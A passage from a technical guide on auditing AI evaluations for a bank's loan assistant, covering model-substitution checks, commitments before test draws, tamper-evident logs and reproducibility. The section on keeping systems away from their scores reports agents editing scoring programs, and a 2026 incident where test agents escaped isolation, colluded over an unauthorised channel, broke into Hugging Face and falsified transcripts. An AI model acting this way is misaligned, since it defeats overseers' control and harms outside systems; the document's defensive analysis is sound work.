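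Those services have had two years to change, so the figure of 11 is out of date. But some of them were further from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have been, which is still a useful warning that an accurate product name can hide a large difference.

### Detecting a substituted model

A provider that charges for an expensive model can save money by answering with a cheap one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 services from three resellers that offer access to well-known models without documenting where that access comes from. Eleven of the services failed a check that compares a model's answers to known fingerprints. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers.

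Zhang and colleagues caution that a lower score shows that the service differs from the official one, but not why. A fingerprint that matches another model is evidence of substitution but not proof, and it does not show intent. A service that passes may also change its source later. Because the researchers chose popular but questionable resellers, their failure rate should not be applied to a bank's contract with an established provider.

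Another test, *KBF* (2026), compares what a suspect service and the official one can recall near the limits of the model's knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions in its trials and raised no false alarms on 16 honest controls. But with only 16 controls, a test with a true false-alarm rate of 17% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none.

Partial substitution is harder to catch. Suppose the loan assistant's developer sends one question in ten to a cheaper model that makes a material error 10% of the time. Nine answers in ten would still come from the approved system, but the overall error rate would rise from 1.2% to about 2.1%, over the bank's limit.

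*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this case. Honest providers also run the same model with different settings, so a sensitive test may wrongly flag them. The method uses a local copy of the claimed model to score how surprising each answer is. It corrects for any shift that affects the whole batch, as a different temperature would, and then counts the individual answers that still look unusual. The alarm threshold comes from running the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

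*API-TAIL* had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When a tenth of 200 requests went to a substitute, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An adapted version of the test by Gao and colleagues, calibrated to tolerate the same honest variation, detected none of the partial substitutions it was tried on.

In one of the three weaker results, *API-TAIL* used default settings and never detected a 10% share of answers from the model's previous release when those answers came from the model developer's own platform. This should worry buyers, because a provider could send some of its traffic to the older version without being noticed.

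### Checking answers against a reference copy

Anyone who holds the weights can use a stricter method. A language model picks each token partly with random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. A verifier with the same weights, settings and seed can repeat the choice and check whether the token is the same. Tiny rounding differences between chips prevent a perfect match, but *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 98% of tokens agreed.

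Their method scores each disagreement by how strongly the verifier's copy favours another token, then averages the scores. It separated a heavily quantized model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, the length of a few short loan answers. Subtler changes took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The verifier also has to decide how much difference to tolerate. For one model, a widely used software package running the unaltered weights produced deviations about as large as those from a mild form of quantization.

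In TOPLOC, an earlier method, the provider sends a compressed record of the largest values computed in the model's final layer, and the verifier recomputes them. Karvonen and colleagues designed an alternative that needs 25% to 75% less data than existing methods and can detect heavy quantization from two tokens. With both methods, the record shows that the claimed model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could produce an answer some other way and then run the real model over it to create a valid record. The provider would still have to pay to run the real model, which would at least remove the financial motive.

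These checks suit a developer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers. If the loan assistant uses a closed model, only the company that holds the weights can run them, and the bank can only compare answers.

### Cheap alarms

The bank can't afford a full identity test every hour, but a simpler check for changes costs very little. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts where two opening words of the response are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model can change which one is more likely. They checked 53 services once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in 8. Hourly checks would have cost an average of 52 cents per service per year.

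Such an alarm does not show what changed or whether the change matters to borrowers. A provider could also recognise the monitoring prompts and keep answering those consistently, as Chauvin and colleagues acknowledged in 2025, so the bank should send its prompts through an ordinary customer account and mix them with normal questions. The bank may also need the developer's help, since a finished product seldom lets customers set the temperature.

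None of these methods replaces the manifest. A new early-repayment fee would change only a few answers, and an identity test with 25 general prompts would probably miss it.

### Binding the developer before drawing the questions

The result would mean little if the developer had built the system around the test questions, even if the bank could prove that customers get exactly the system that passed.

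Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, showed that a dishonest developer can cheat audits that rely on cryptographic proofs to keep the model secret. The proofs worked as designed, and the certified model was the one in use. But a developer that knew the audit data before it had to commit to a model could get a certificate for over 99% accuracy with a model that scored under 30% on fresh cases from the same source. In some experiments, knowing a small part of the audit data was enough. Common statistical comparisons between the training data and the audit data did not expose the deception.

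Researchers who reviewed nine published certification schemes judged six to be at least partly vulnerable. Three of those six lacked enough detail for a firm verdict, but their designers had proposed using public test data, which a developer could study in advance.

The main experiments used decision trees, which are much simpler than language models, and the results for neural networks are preliminary. The drop from 99% to 30% is therefore a poor guide to how large the drop would be for a loan assistant. But the procedure has the same weakness when applied to a language model, which can also learn the answers to questions its developer has seen.

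The remedy is for the developer to commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh test cases, and for nobody to calculate the score until both steps are done. Luck and colleagues proved that a pass under this procedure also provides evidence about cases outside the test. With 10,000 cases, an auditor can keep the chance of each kind of wrong verdict below one in a thousand, but a model that passes a 2% limit could still have a true error rate of up to 6%. With 40,000 cases, that ceiling falls to 4%. These formulas hold for any error rate, so they require more cases than necessary when errors are rare. The exact calculation behind rule B can support a 2% limit with 500 questions, though only at 95% confidence.

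For the loan assistant, the evaluator would freeze its plan, the developer would hand over the hash of its manifest, and the bank would then draw the 500 questions. The plan in the previous section takes them from last quarter's customer messages. If the developer has already seen those messages, perhaps in a pilot, the bank should use messages that arrive after the commitment.

The questions also lose most of their value once the test is over. If the assistant runs on the developer's servers, the developer receives all 500 questions and could save them. Even if the contract forbids this, the bank would struggle to detect a breach. It is safer to draw new questions for each test that counts.

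### Blind test data at NIST

In July 2026 NIST launched a public programme that applies part of this remedy. The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) tests models on data that their developers have not seen. Organisations can submit a suitable dataset and a task, and NIST measures leading models on them. Developers can volunteer models and learn how they compare with others on the same data. NIST acts as a neutral host and plans to publish the scores with measures of uncertainty.

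The programme began with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the tests cover quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos. NIST plans to expand in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks, but has not set dates for them. It warns that scores on the current tests may not carry over to new tasks, and that a published result is not an endorsement.

AITE makes it much harder for developers to train on the test, although a blind dataset can still leak if NIST uses it many times and developers learn from each score. It does less to link a score to the product being sold. The leaderboard will identify each model by name, so a buyer would still have to find out whether the product on offer is the one NIST tested. NIST plans to add language tasks later, and a group of banks could then contribute loan questions.

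### How long a result stays valid

A result for the loan assistant should last until something changes that could plausibly move the error rate. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining periodic in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's management, with reviews after major events and automated monitoring of fast-changing software. The bank can turn this into a schedule in its contract:

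| Change | Who must report it | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | The developer, which needs the same promise from its model provider | Suspended until the new version passes a full test |
| Rewritten system prompt, or a new tool or permission | The developer | Suspended until a full test |
| New safeguards or reasoning setting | The developer | Suspended until a full test, unless the bank agrees to a shorter one |
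| New serving software or numerical precision | The developer or its provider | Suspended until an identity test finds no meaningful difference |
| New price list | Whoever maintains the list, often the bank itself | Suspended for questions about fees and rates until a short test |
| Serious customer complaint or failed identity test | Whoever discovers it | Suspended if an investigation cannot quickly explain it |

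The developer should give the bank the promised notice before a change takes effect, since the replies from Lambda and Nebius AI suggest that providers may not volunteer details afterwards. The bank has duties too, because if its product team adds a new type of mortgage, the original 500 questions will not have covered it, even though the assistant is the same.

Suspending the result after every change would be unworkable if the developer adjusts its software every week. The short tests are meant for these frequent changes. After a new price list, for example, the assistant could pass rule B by answering 149 fresh questions about fees and rates without an error. One error would not necessarily mean the assistant had got worse, but the bank would need to ask more questions to find out.

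Security fixes are the hardest case, because customers may be at risk until the developer installs them. The bank could allow such a fix immediately, have staff check a sample of answers for a few days, and then run the missing test.

### An update to the loan assistant

Suppose the bank approved the assistant in June. In September the developer announces that it will move to a newer version of the underlying model, which it says is more accurate. The new version may well be more accurate, but the June result covers only the old one.

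The bank asks for the new manifest and compares it to the one from June. The model entry differs, as expected, but so does the system prompt, a change the developer had not mentioned. The developer explains that the new model needed shorter instructions, and the bank records both changes.

After the developer hands over the hash of the new manifest, the bank draws 500 questions from messages that customers sent in the following weeks. The evaluator applies the same rubric and decision rule. It can also rerun the June questions to see which answers have changed, but that score should not count towards the verdict because the developer may have kept the questions. Under rule B, the new version would pass with 3 material errors on the fresh questions and fail with 9.

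Customers stay on the old version in the meantime, if it is still available. The developer should ask its model provider how long the old version will stay available, and the bank should get that date in writing. If the provider withdraws the old version before the new test is complete, the bank will have no approved assistant, and its staff will have to answer the loan questions.

Once the new version is live, the bank sends the identity prompts from a customer account and compares the answers to the reference the evaluator saved during the September test. Comparing them to the June reference would set off an alarm for a change the bank has already approved.

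## Keeping records in which tampering shows

At the end of the September test, the evaluator gives the bank a folder with 500 transcripts and 500 scores. Anyone with access to the folder could have changed a wrong fee to the right one, and the edited file would look like all the others. The bank can't prevent this, but it can ask the evaluator to keep the records so that later changes are easy to detect.

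### What to record for each question

The harness should write a record for every question while the test is running. The record for question 137 might contain the following:

| Item | Entry for question 137 |
|---|---|
| Case | Question 137 of 500, run 1 |
| Input | The customer's exact words, and the hash of the manifest that lists the assistant's instructions and price lists |
| Output | The complete answer, exactly as the assistant returned it |
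| Tool calls | One request to the price list, and the reply |
| Settings | Temperature, limit on answer length, and the seed if the provider offers one |
| Errors | The first attempt timed out; the harness tried again after ten seconds |
| Score | No material error, with the grader's reason |
| Grader | The exact model version, the grading prompt, rubric 1.0, and the name of anyone who checked the score |
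| Time | When the answer and the score began and ended |

The entry for errors is easy to neglect. Retrying after a timeout is harmless, but if the harness retries after a wrong answer, the test no longer measures what customers experience. The bank can tell which happened only if the record includes every attempt. A missing score also needs an explicit entry, because software may otherwise record it as a pass or a fail, as it did in the airline test that Liu corrected.

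Answers and scores belong in separate sets of records. The evaluator should close all 500 answer records before anyone scores them, and each score record should include the hash of the answer it refers to. Otherwise someone who saw a bad score could replace the answer and score the new one.

### Hashes, chains and trees

The simplest protection is a list of hashes. The evaluator hashes each record as soon as the harness writes it and sends the bank all 500 hashes, which take up 16,000 bytes. This may be enough for one test with one reader, but it becomes clumsy when a regulator and other banks also want to check records, since each needs a trustworthy copy of the whole list.

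A hash chain reduces the list to a single value. The evaluator hashes the first two records' hashes together, then hashes the result, called a link, with the hash of the third record, and so on to the end. The last value depends on every record and on their order, so a change to question 137 alters every link from there on. But to check question 137 by itself, the bank needs the previous link and the hashes of all 363 later records. If someone deletes the last 20 records, the shorter chain also still looks valid unless the bank already has the final value or knows how many records to expect.

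A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes it cheaper to check one record. The evaluator hashes the records, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one value remains, the root. With eight records, the tree looks like this:

```
                    root
                 /        \
              1-4          5-8
             /   \        /   \
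          1-2    3-4    5-6    7-8
          / \    / \    / \    / \
         1   2  3   4  5   6  7   8
```

Each number in the bottom row stands for the hash of one record. Every label above that row stands for the hash of the two values below it. Suppose the bank has the root and wants to check record 6. The evaluator sends the bank record 6 and three hashes, labelled 5, 7-8 and 1-4 in the diagram.

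1. The bank hashes record 6, which gives it value 6.
2. It joins values 5 and 6 and hashes them to get 5-6.
3. It joins 5-6 and 7-8 and hashes them to get 5-8.
4. It joins 1-4 and 5-8, hashes them and compares the result with the root.

If anyone has changed a single character of record 6, the result will differ from the root. The bank doesn't have to see the other seven records, which is useful when they contain other customers' questions.

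Each doubling of the number of records adds one hash to this check. The bank's 500 records require at most nine hashes, because nine doublings reach 512. SHA-256 hashes are 32 bytes long, so nine take up 288 bytes. The saving is much greater for large logs. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimated that a chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that one event belonged to a log of 80 million, while their tree needed 3 kilobytes.

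A tree can also show that the evaluator has only added records to a log. If the evaluator published a root after the first four records, that root was the value 1-4 in the diagram. Anyone who kept it needs only the value 5-8 to calculate the final root. If the result matches the published final root, the first four records are still there and unchanged. An evaluator that publishes a root after every 100 questions therefore cannot later improve an early answer without leaving evidence.

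The evaluator then protects the root by signing it together with the number of records, getting an independent timestamp, as it did for the plan, and publishing the signed root in a transparency log where outsiders can find it. For the loan test, the evaluator should do all this for the answers before scoring begins, and again for the scores.

Research on such logs began with a somewhat different threat, an attacker who takes over the machine that keeps the log. The method in Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) stops the attacker from reading earlier entries, or from changing or destroying them unnoticed. It assumes that the machine could be trusted until the attack. Crosby and Wallach instead treated the keeper of the log as untrustworthy from the start. This is closer to the bank's position, because the evaluator itself may want to change the records.

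Crosby and Wallach also point out that tampering stays hidden until somebody looks for it. If a log's keeper knows that nobody will check a certain entry, it can alter that entry without being caught. The bank should therefore check some records at random.

### Lessons from website certificates

The best-developed transparency logs record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Browsers accept certificates from many authorities, and a careless or dishonest authority could issue one that lets an impostor pose as a bank. Certificate Transparency puts these certificates in public logs, where the bank can look for any issued in its name that it did not request.

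*RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) sets out version 2.0 of this system, including exact rules for building and checking the tree. For example, when the number of records is not a power of two, the tree splits at the largest power of two below it, so 500 records divide into 256 and 244. The rules also add one marker byte before hashing a record and a different one before hashing a pair of hashes. Without these markers, someone could try to pass off a pair as a record.

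Version 2.0 officially replaces the original 2013 standard, RFC 6962, but log operators have been moving from the original to another design, Static CT, which keeps the same kind of tree in ordinary files instead of a database. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, planned to close its RFC 6962 logs in February 2026, according to Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*. Those logs cost it close to a million dollars a year. The first Static CT log costs about $10,000 a year to run, according to Feisty Duck, which publishes a cryptography newsletter. Ayer (2026), in *static-ct-api v1.1.0*, announced version 1.1.0 of the Static CT specification in March.

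Operators of the older logs could accept a certificate and promise to add it later, usually within 24 hours. Aas reports that the operators of several important logs broke this promise. Static CT removes the delay. An evaluator that registers a test should also wait for proof that its entry is in the log before starting the test.

Certificate logs accept only certificates, so the evaluator needs another log for its roots. The same method would work because, as Laurie and colleagues note, it can cover any kind of data as long as someone decides what the log will accept.

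One weakness would also carry over. A dishonest operator could show the bank one version of the log and a regulator another, each with a valid tree. *RFC 9162* does not solve this, and Laurie and colleagues conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. Crosby and Wallach propose that the people who receive roots compare them, which the bank and the regulator could do with one email.

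### Records of a fixed size

Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proposes a different form of record that represents each event by a fixed number of hashes, typically 8 to 12, for items such as the input, the output, the model version and the link to the rest of the log. The organisation that creates the record then signs the whole set. With 32-byte hashes, 12 items take up 384 bytes plus the signature, whether the customer wrote one line or three pages, so someone who sees only the stored records cannot tell from their length which customer sent a long complaint.

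The hash of an entire transcript also has a fixed length, so the bank would benefit from hashing the items separately mainly because a reviewer could then check one item without reading the others, such as confirming the model version without reading the customer's question. Items with few possible values, such as the score, would need a random value added before hashing, as in the plan.

Kao leaves such choices to whoever designs the system, and does not cover key management. The records can go into either a chain or a tree, so they supplement the methods above. They also take little computing power to produce. A prototype created about 35,000 records a second on a single processor core, although the test used made-up events. Kao's company has applied for patents on some details of its implementation, which a bank should look into before building on the idea.

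### Runs that nobody reports

When a record matches the published root, the bank knows that nobody has changed it since publication. The record could still have been false from the start, a problem that attestation can help with. The records could also be irrelevant or incomplete. The bank dealt with relevance by drawing the questions from its own customers' messages, and since it has the full list, it would notice if 20 of the 500 questions were missing. But it would not notice if an entire run were missing.

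If the assistant's true error rate is 3%, a single run of 500 questions would show an error rate of 2% or less about 11.5% of the time, and the best of five independent runs would do so about 46% of the time. If only the best run were reported, its transcripts would all be authentic and their hashes would match.

Rule B, which allows at most 4 errors, makes this much harder but does not rule it out. If each run uses fresh questions, an assistant with a true error rate of exactly 2% has about a 3% chance of passing a single run and about a 13% chance of passing at least one of five. An evaluator that repeated the same 500 questions would gain less, because questions that are hard for the assistant stay hard, but it would still gain something because the assistant's answers vary from run to run.

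The remedy is to register every run before it starts and to account for each one afterwards:

1. The evaluator enters a run number in the log, along with the run's purpose and the hashes of the plan and the developer's manifest.
2. The bank checks the entry and only then releases the questions.
3. When the run ends, the evaluator adds the root of its records. If the run stopped early, it adds the root of whatever records exist and gives the reason.
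4. The final report lists every run number, including pilots and failures.

A crashed run is not suspicious as long as it appears in the list. The bank might ask more about a run that stopped after 300 answers, 9 of which were wrong.

Certificate Transparency relies on a similar rule. Its designers intend browsers eventually to reject any certificate that is not in a log, which would force authorities to log every certificate. The bank can likewise refuse any result from an unregistered run. But an evaluator can still learn from such a run whether a formal one is likely to pass, whereas an unlogged certificate is useless once browsers reject it.

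The bank therefore needs a count of runs that does not come from the evaluator. It could supply the account the evaluator uses to reach the assistant, then count the requests. One run should produce 500 requests plus any recorded retries, so a total of 2,500 would need an explanation. The bank could also release the questions in the morning and require the root of the answers by the evening, which would leave less time for rehearsals. Neither check works if the developer secretly gives the evaluator a second account. The developer should have to declare all the access it granted, although the bank would then depend on the developer's honesty.

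### Keeping a system away from its own scores

A dishonest evaluator could falsify records, and so could the system under test. If the system can access the records or the scorer, it may change them.

AI agents that develop software sometimes work in a folder that also contains the program that scores them. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested what agents do in that position. The researchers gave agents three machine-learning tasks, including classifying credit risk, and asked them to improve their scores, without telling them to cheat. When the agents could edit the scoring program, they tampered with the scoring in half the runs. When the researchers calculated the score with a clean copy that the agents could not reach, no run ended with a falsified score. This protection made the typical run take 25% to 31% longer.

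The figure of one half is weak evidence about current systems. Both language models in the study were small and old, and the researchers counted any change to how the program calculated or reported the score, which could include clumsy edits not meant to deceive. They also combined the results of two kinds of agent, so the total would be exactly half if one kind always edited the program and the other never did.

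Atinafu and Cohen's evidence for the defence is stronger. They also ran scripted attacks that tried both to change the scorer and to read the hidden test data. Protecting only one of the two left the other exposed. With both protected, all 240 attacks failed.

In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability, much more capable agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test scored them.

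The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so many of them looked for ways to falsify what it would see. METR found false entries in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined. All the falsification it saw was small in scale, but it could not rule out having missed something more sophisticated. In the cases it saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not human readers. The scorer did not make the check they feared. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the falsification did not improve the agents' scores.

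METR examined only agents that had used the unauthorised channel, so the 7% does not estimate how often AI systems falsify records in general. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, some of which were missing a small part of the activity. OpenAI set the period under investigation, which ended on 13 July. According to OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters six days later.

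Hashing those transcripts would not have exposed the false entries, because a hash reveals only changes made after it is calculated, and the entries were already false when the system saved them. The software that records a test therefore has to run outside the system under test and observe what the system does, rather than rely on the system's own account. Storing the records outside the system's environment also helps. Some of the agents found that they could edit or delete log files in their own environment, but they correctly concluded that those were not the authoritative copies.

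OpenAI monitored its agents' reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and it now requires such monitoring whenever it tests equally or more capable models with tools. It also found that the difficulty of the tasks had contributed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Evaluators have good reason to remove impossible questions before a test, because a persistent system may have no way to score on them except by cheating.

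Outside evaluators face the same risk. According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted scope in a routine test that it began on 25 July. Two involved an OpenAI model and the rest another company's models.

A loan assistant that only answers questions is very unlikely to attack anything, but basic separation takes little effort. The evaluator should run the harness, the scorer and the log on machines that the assistant cannot reach, and give the assistant's account no access to the rubric or the signing key. It should also send each new root to the bank immediately. The separation cannot be complete, because the grader has to read the assistant's answers, which might contain text that misleads it. People who recheck a sample of the scores can catch some of these cases.

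### Formats, keys and deletions

Many mismatches will be accidents, so anyone who finds one should compare the copies before alleging fraud. If a reviewer opens a file of scores in a spreadsheet and saves it, the program may turn 0.70 into 0.7. The score is the same, but the hash is different. The evaluator should hash the files exactly as the harness wrote them, keep them unchanged and convert only copies. If programs produce records in different formats, the evaluator may need software to convert them to a common one. Kao warns that such software becomes one more thing to trust, so the reviewer should receive the originals as well.

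If the evaluator loses its signing key, its old signatures remain valid, and the bank can still check them with the public key it saved. The evaluator then needs a new key and a reliable way to show that the key is its own, such as a signed letter or a meeting in person. Theft is worse, because a thief could sign a false root and put last month's date on it. The independent timestamp limits the damage, since the thief cannot obtain one for a past date. The machine can protect earlier entries in a log by replacing its secret key after every entry and erasing the old one, so that an intruder gets only the latest key.

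If the evaluator encrypts the transcripts and then loses the key, the hashes will survive but nobody will be able to read the answers. At least two people should hold copies of the key, one of them at the bank.

Customers' loan questions may contain names, debts and medical details, and a customer may have a legal right to have them deleted. A log that never removes anything seems to conflict with that right, so the evaluator should keep personal data out of the log. It can remove names before the test, publish only hashes, and add a separate random value to each record before hashing it. When a customer asks for deletion, the evaluator erases the record and its random value but keeps the hash. The tree still works for the other 499 records. Lawyers may have to decide whether the remaining hash counts as personal data.

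A dishonest evaluator could also cite privacy as an excuse to delete answers. If it erased five with material errors, no reviewer could score them again. The evaluator should therefore record who requested each deletion and when, and independent reviewers should rescore the answers soon after the test. For large logs, Crosby and Wallach describe a way to delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that no others were deleted.

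The most basic mistake is to leave both the records and the root with the evaluator alone. If nobody else has the root, the evaluator can change a transcript, rebuild the tree and sign the new root, and every check will still pass. The bank needs its own copy of the root from the day of the test. It also needs a copy of the records, encrypted if necessary, because it can use the root to detect that a transcript is missing but not to recover it.

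Public logs are not permanent either. *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, a discussion about one certificate log, mentions that operators have sometimes mishandled closures and that logs have shut down before their official retirement. Volunteers can rescue some of the data. *An update on Google-hosted Mirrors* (Boneff, 2026) reports that the Internet Archive now holds old certificate logs that Google had been copying. A bank that wants to keep its evidence for seven years, the period the PCAOB requires of auditors, should keep its own copies of the signed root, the timestamp and the proof of the log entry.

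## Reconstructing the evaluation from its records

A matching root shows that nobody has edited the transcripts since the test. The bank still has to find out whether they support the evaluator's figure of 6 material errors in 500 answers. A reviewer can check that figure in three ways, listed here from cheapest to most expensive:

| Check | What the reviewer does | What the reviewer needs | What it can find |
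|---|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring | Applies the same rubric to the saved answers | Transcripts, rubric, original scores, and the grader's exact version and prompt | Wrong totals, missing scores, careless or lenient scoring |
| Re-running | Puts the same 500 questions to the same assistant | All of the above, plus the harness, its settings, the manifest and the price lists from the day of the test | A lucky run, invented transcripts, undisclosed settings |
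| Replication | Tests the same claim with new questions or a new method | The claim, the definition of a material error and the rule for choosing questions | Questions that were too easy, and faults that a re-run would repeat |

The reviewer can begin without the evaluator's help if the evaluator's file meets the PCAOB's standard, which requires that an experienced auditor with no connection to the work could follow it. Re-scoring the original answers should come before re-running the evaluation, because a re-run is pointless if the original count does not follow from those answers. Re-scoring is also quick in this case, since one person spending three minutes on each answer can read all 500 in 25 hours.

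A re-run requires the same reading again and access to the assistant. In tests of AI agents, the run itself can be the main expense. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that testing one model on a set of puzzle games cost $26,000.

### Scoring the saved answers again

The reviewer first adds up the saved scores, then runs the same version of the grader on the same answers. If the total is no longer 6, the cause could be an arithmetic error, a software fault or randomness in the grader. The International Network asks evaluators to keep logs from both the grader and the system under test, and the reviewer can use these logs to find the answers whose scores changed.

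Two lending specialists then score the answers without seeing the original scores or each other's, because someone who knows that an answer has already passed may score it more leniently.

The simplest measure of the two specialists' agreement is the share of answers on which they reach the same verdict, but this is almost useless when errors are rare. Suppose one specialist flags 6 of the 500 answers and the other flags 8, with 4 flagged by both. They disagree on 6 answers, so they agree on 98.8%. They would still agree on 98.8% if the second specialist had flagged nothing, perhaps without reading any answers.

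Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance, given how often each of them flags an answer:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is about 97.2%, which gives a kappa of about 0.57. Kappa is 0 for the specialist who flagged nothing and 1 for perfect agreement. Two reviewers who classified 730 recommendations for *Evaluation Cards* reached kappas between 0.865 and 0.895 on the categories that allowed only one label. A kappa of 0.57 suggests that the rubric is still unclear, but this value rests on very few answers. If the specialists had agreed on one more of the answers they flagged, kappa would be 0.71.

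The bank should also check whether the disagreement changes the verdict. Both specialists flagged the same 4 answers, and they disagreed about 6 more, so the error count could be anywhere from 4 to 10. Under rule A, which compares the observed rate with the 2% limit, the assistant passes with either number. Under rule B, which allows at most 4 errors to leave a margin for chance, it passes with 4 and fails with 10, so the specialists have to discuss the 6 disputed answers. The file should record how they settled each one.

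In a test with many thousands of answers, people can read only a sample. The International Network suggests prediction-powered inference, which uses such a sample to correct the grader's total. If the grader flags 1.2% of all answers, and in a random sample people find an error rate 0.5 percentage points higher than the grader's, the corrected rate is 1.7%. The sample must be large when errors are this rare, because 0.5% of a sample of 200 is one answer.

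If re-scoring confirms the count, the bank knows that the saved answers give a count of 6 under this rubric, but not whether the assistant would give those answers again.

### Why the same question gets different answers

Even an unchanged assistant will rarely give the same 500 answers twice, partly because the model is designed to pick each token with some randomness. At a temperature of 0 it always takes the most probable token, which should make its answer to a given question the same every time, but the answers often still differ.

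One reason is floating-point arithmetic, in which computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of an addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with the 1,000, each 4 is lost to rounding and the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Rounding differences inside a language model are far smaller, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chooses. The answers may then diverge, because the model chooses each token based on the ones before it.

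The order of addition varies mainly because a provider's server handles requests from several customers together in a batch, and it divides up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, rejects the common explanation that the main cause is the unpredictable order in which the many processors inside a chip finish their work. The same batch produces exactly the same results each time, but no single customer can control how busy the server is.

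The lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens, New York, while 8 gave it as New York City. The lab then changed the software so that it adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the software slower, and in a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

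Both birthplaces are correct, so a scorer would have treated those answers alike. But small numerical differences can also change scores. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models on 12 hardware set-ups that differed in the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size. The models always took the most probable token. On a competition with 30 mathematics problems, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. The paper's summary calls this a variation of up to 9%, but the gap between the best and worst set-ups was larger, because a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average.

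The bank should give more weight to their results on a test of 500 problems, the same size as its own. The standard deviations on that test were between 0.8 and 1.6 percentage points, or about 4 to 8 problems. The loan assistant's score would probably vary less, because those models got far more than 1% of the problems wrong, so more of their verdicts could change. But the assistant passed under rule A by only four answers, and a change of hardware could conceivably remove much of that margin.

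Most models calculate with 16-bit numbers. When Yuan and colleagues used 32-bit numbers, which have more digits, the variation on these tests almost disappeared. They recommend that evaluators either run the test once at the higher precision or run it several times with random sampling and report error bars.

### What engineers have fixed since 2025

People who run an open model themselves can now get repeatable answers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced a repeatable mode for SGLang, a program for running language models, that slows it by about 34%. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the mode is still off by default. The mode also works at temperatures above 0, because a fixed seed makes the random choices repeatable.

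A similar mode in another widely used program, vLLM, was still in beta in November 2026. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists AMD and Intel chips as supported, whereas an earlier version required recent NVIDIA chips.

Even when a model's answer no longer depends on the batch, it can still depend on the chip. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared three types of NVIDIA chip on 12 combinations of model and test. With ordinary settings, the text differed between at least two of the chips for 31% to 100% of problems. A method from Yuan and colleagues that calculates at higher precision reduced this to 0.51% or less. Cooper and colleagues went further by fixing the order of addition in the operations that account for most of the computation. The text then differed for only one problem across all 12 combinations,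 and the final answer to that problem was the same on every chip.

More digits make disagreements rarer but cannot rule them out, because near-ties are common. At about one position in a hundred, the most likely token was at most about 10% more likely than the second. An answer of 300 tokens would contain about three such positions.

Cooper and colleagues also found a cause unrelated to arithmetic. One model's standard prompt includes the current date, so runs on different days received slightly different prompts. Up to 37.6% of answers differed as a result, which looked like a hardware problem. A loan assistant's instructions may well include the date, since interest rates change. The reviewer should set the date to the day of the original test and supply that day's price list.

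These fixes do little for the bank if the developer rents its model, because the provider chooses the chips and the batches. The International Network warns evaluators to expect some variation even at temperature 0. The reviewer should therefore compare the verdict on each answer rather than its wording.

### A re-run that finds 13 errors

Suppose the reviewer asks the assistant the 500 questions again and finds 13 material errors instead of 6, a rate of 2.6%. Under rule A, the result changes from a pass to a fail, while under rule B the assistant fails both the original test and the re-run.

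One way to compare the runs is to treat them as separate samples. Their rates differ by 1.4 percentage points. If the true rate had not changed, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.86 points, which measures how much the difference varies by chance. The z-score is therefore about 1.6 (1.4 / 0.86). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in ten.

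That calculation ignores the fact that both runs used the same questions. Because the evaluator kept a score for every question, the reviewer can compare them case by case:

| | No error in the re-run | Error in the re-run |
|---|---|---|
| **No error in the first run** | 485 | 9 |
| **Error in the first run** | 2 | 4 |

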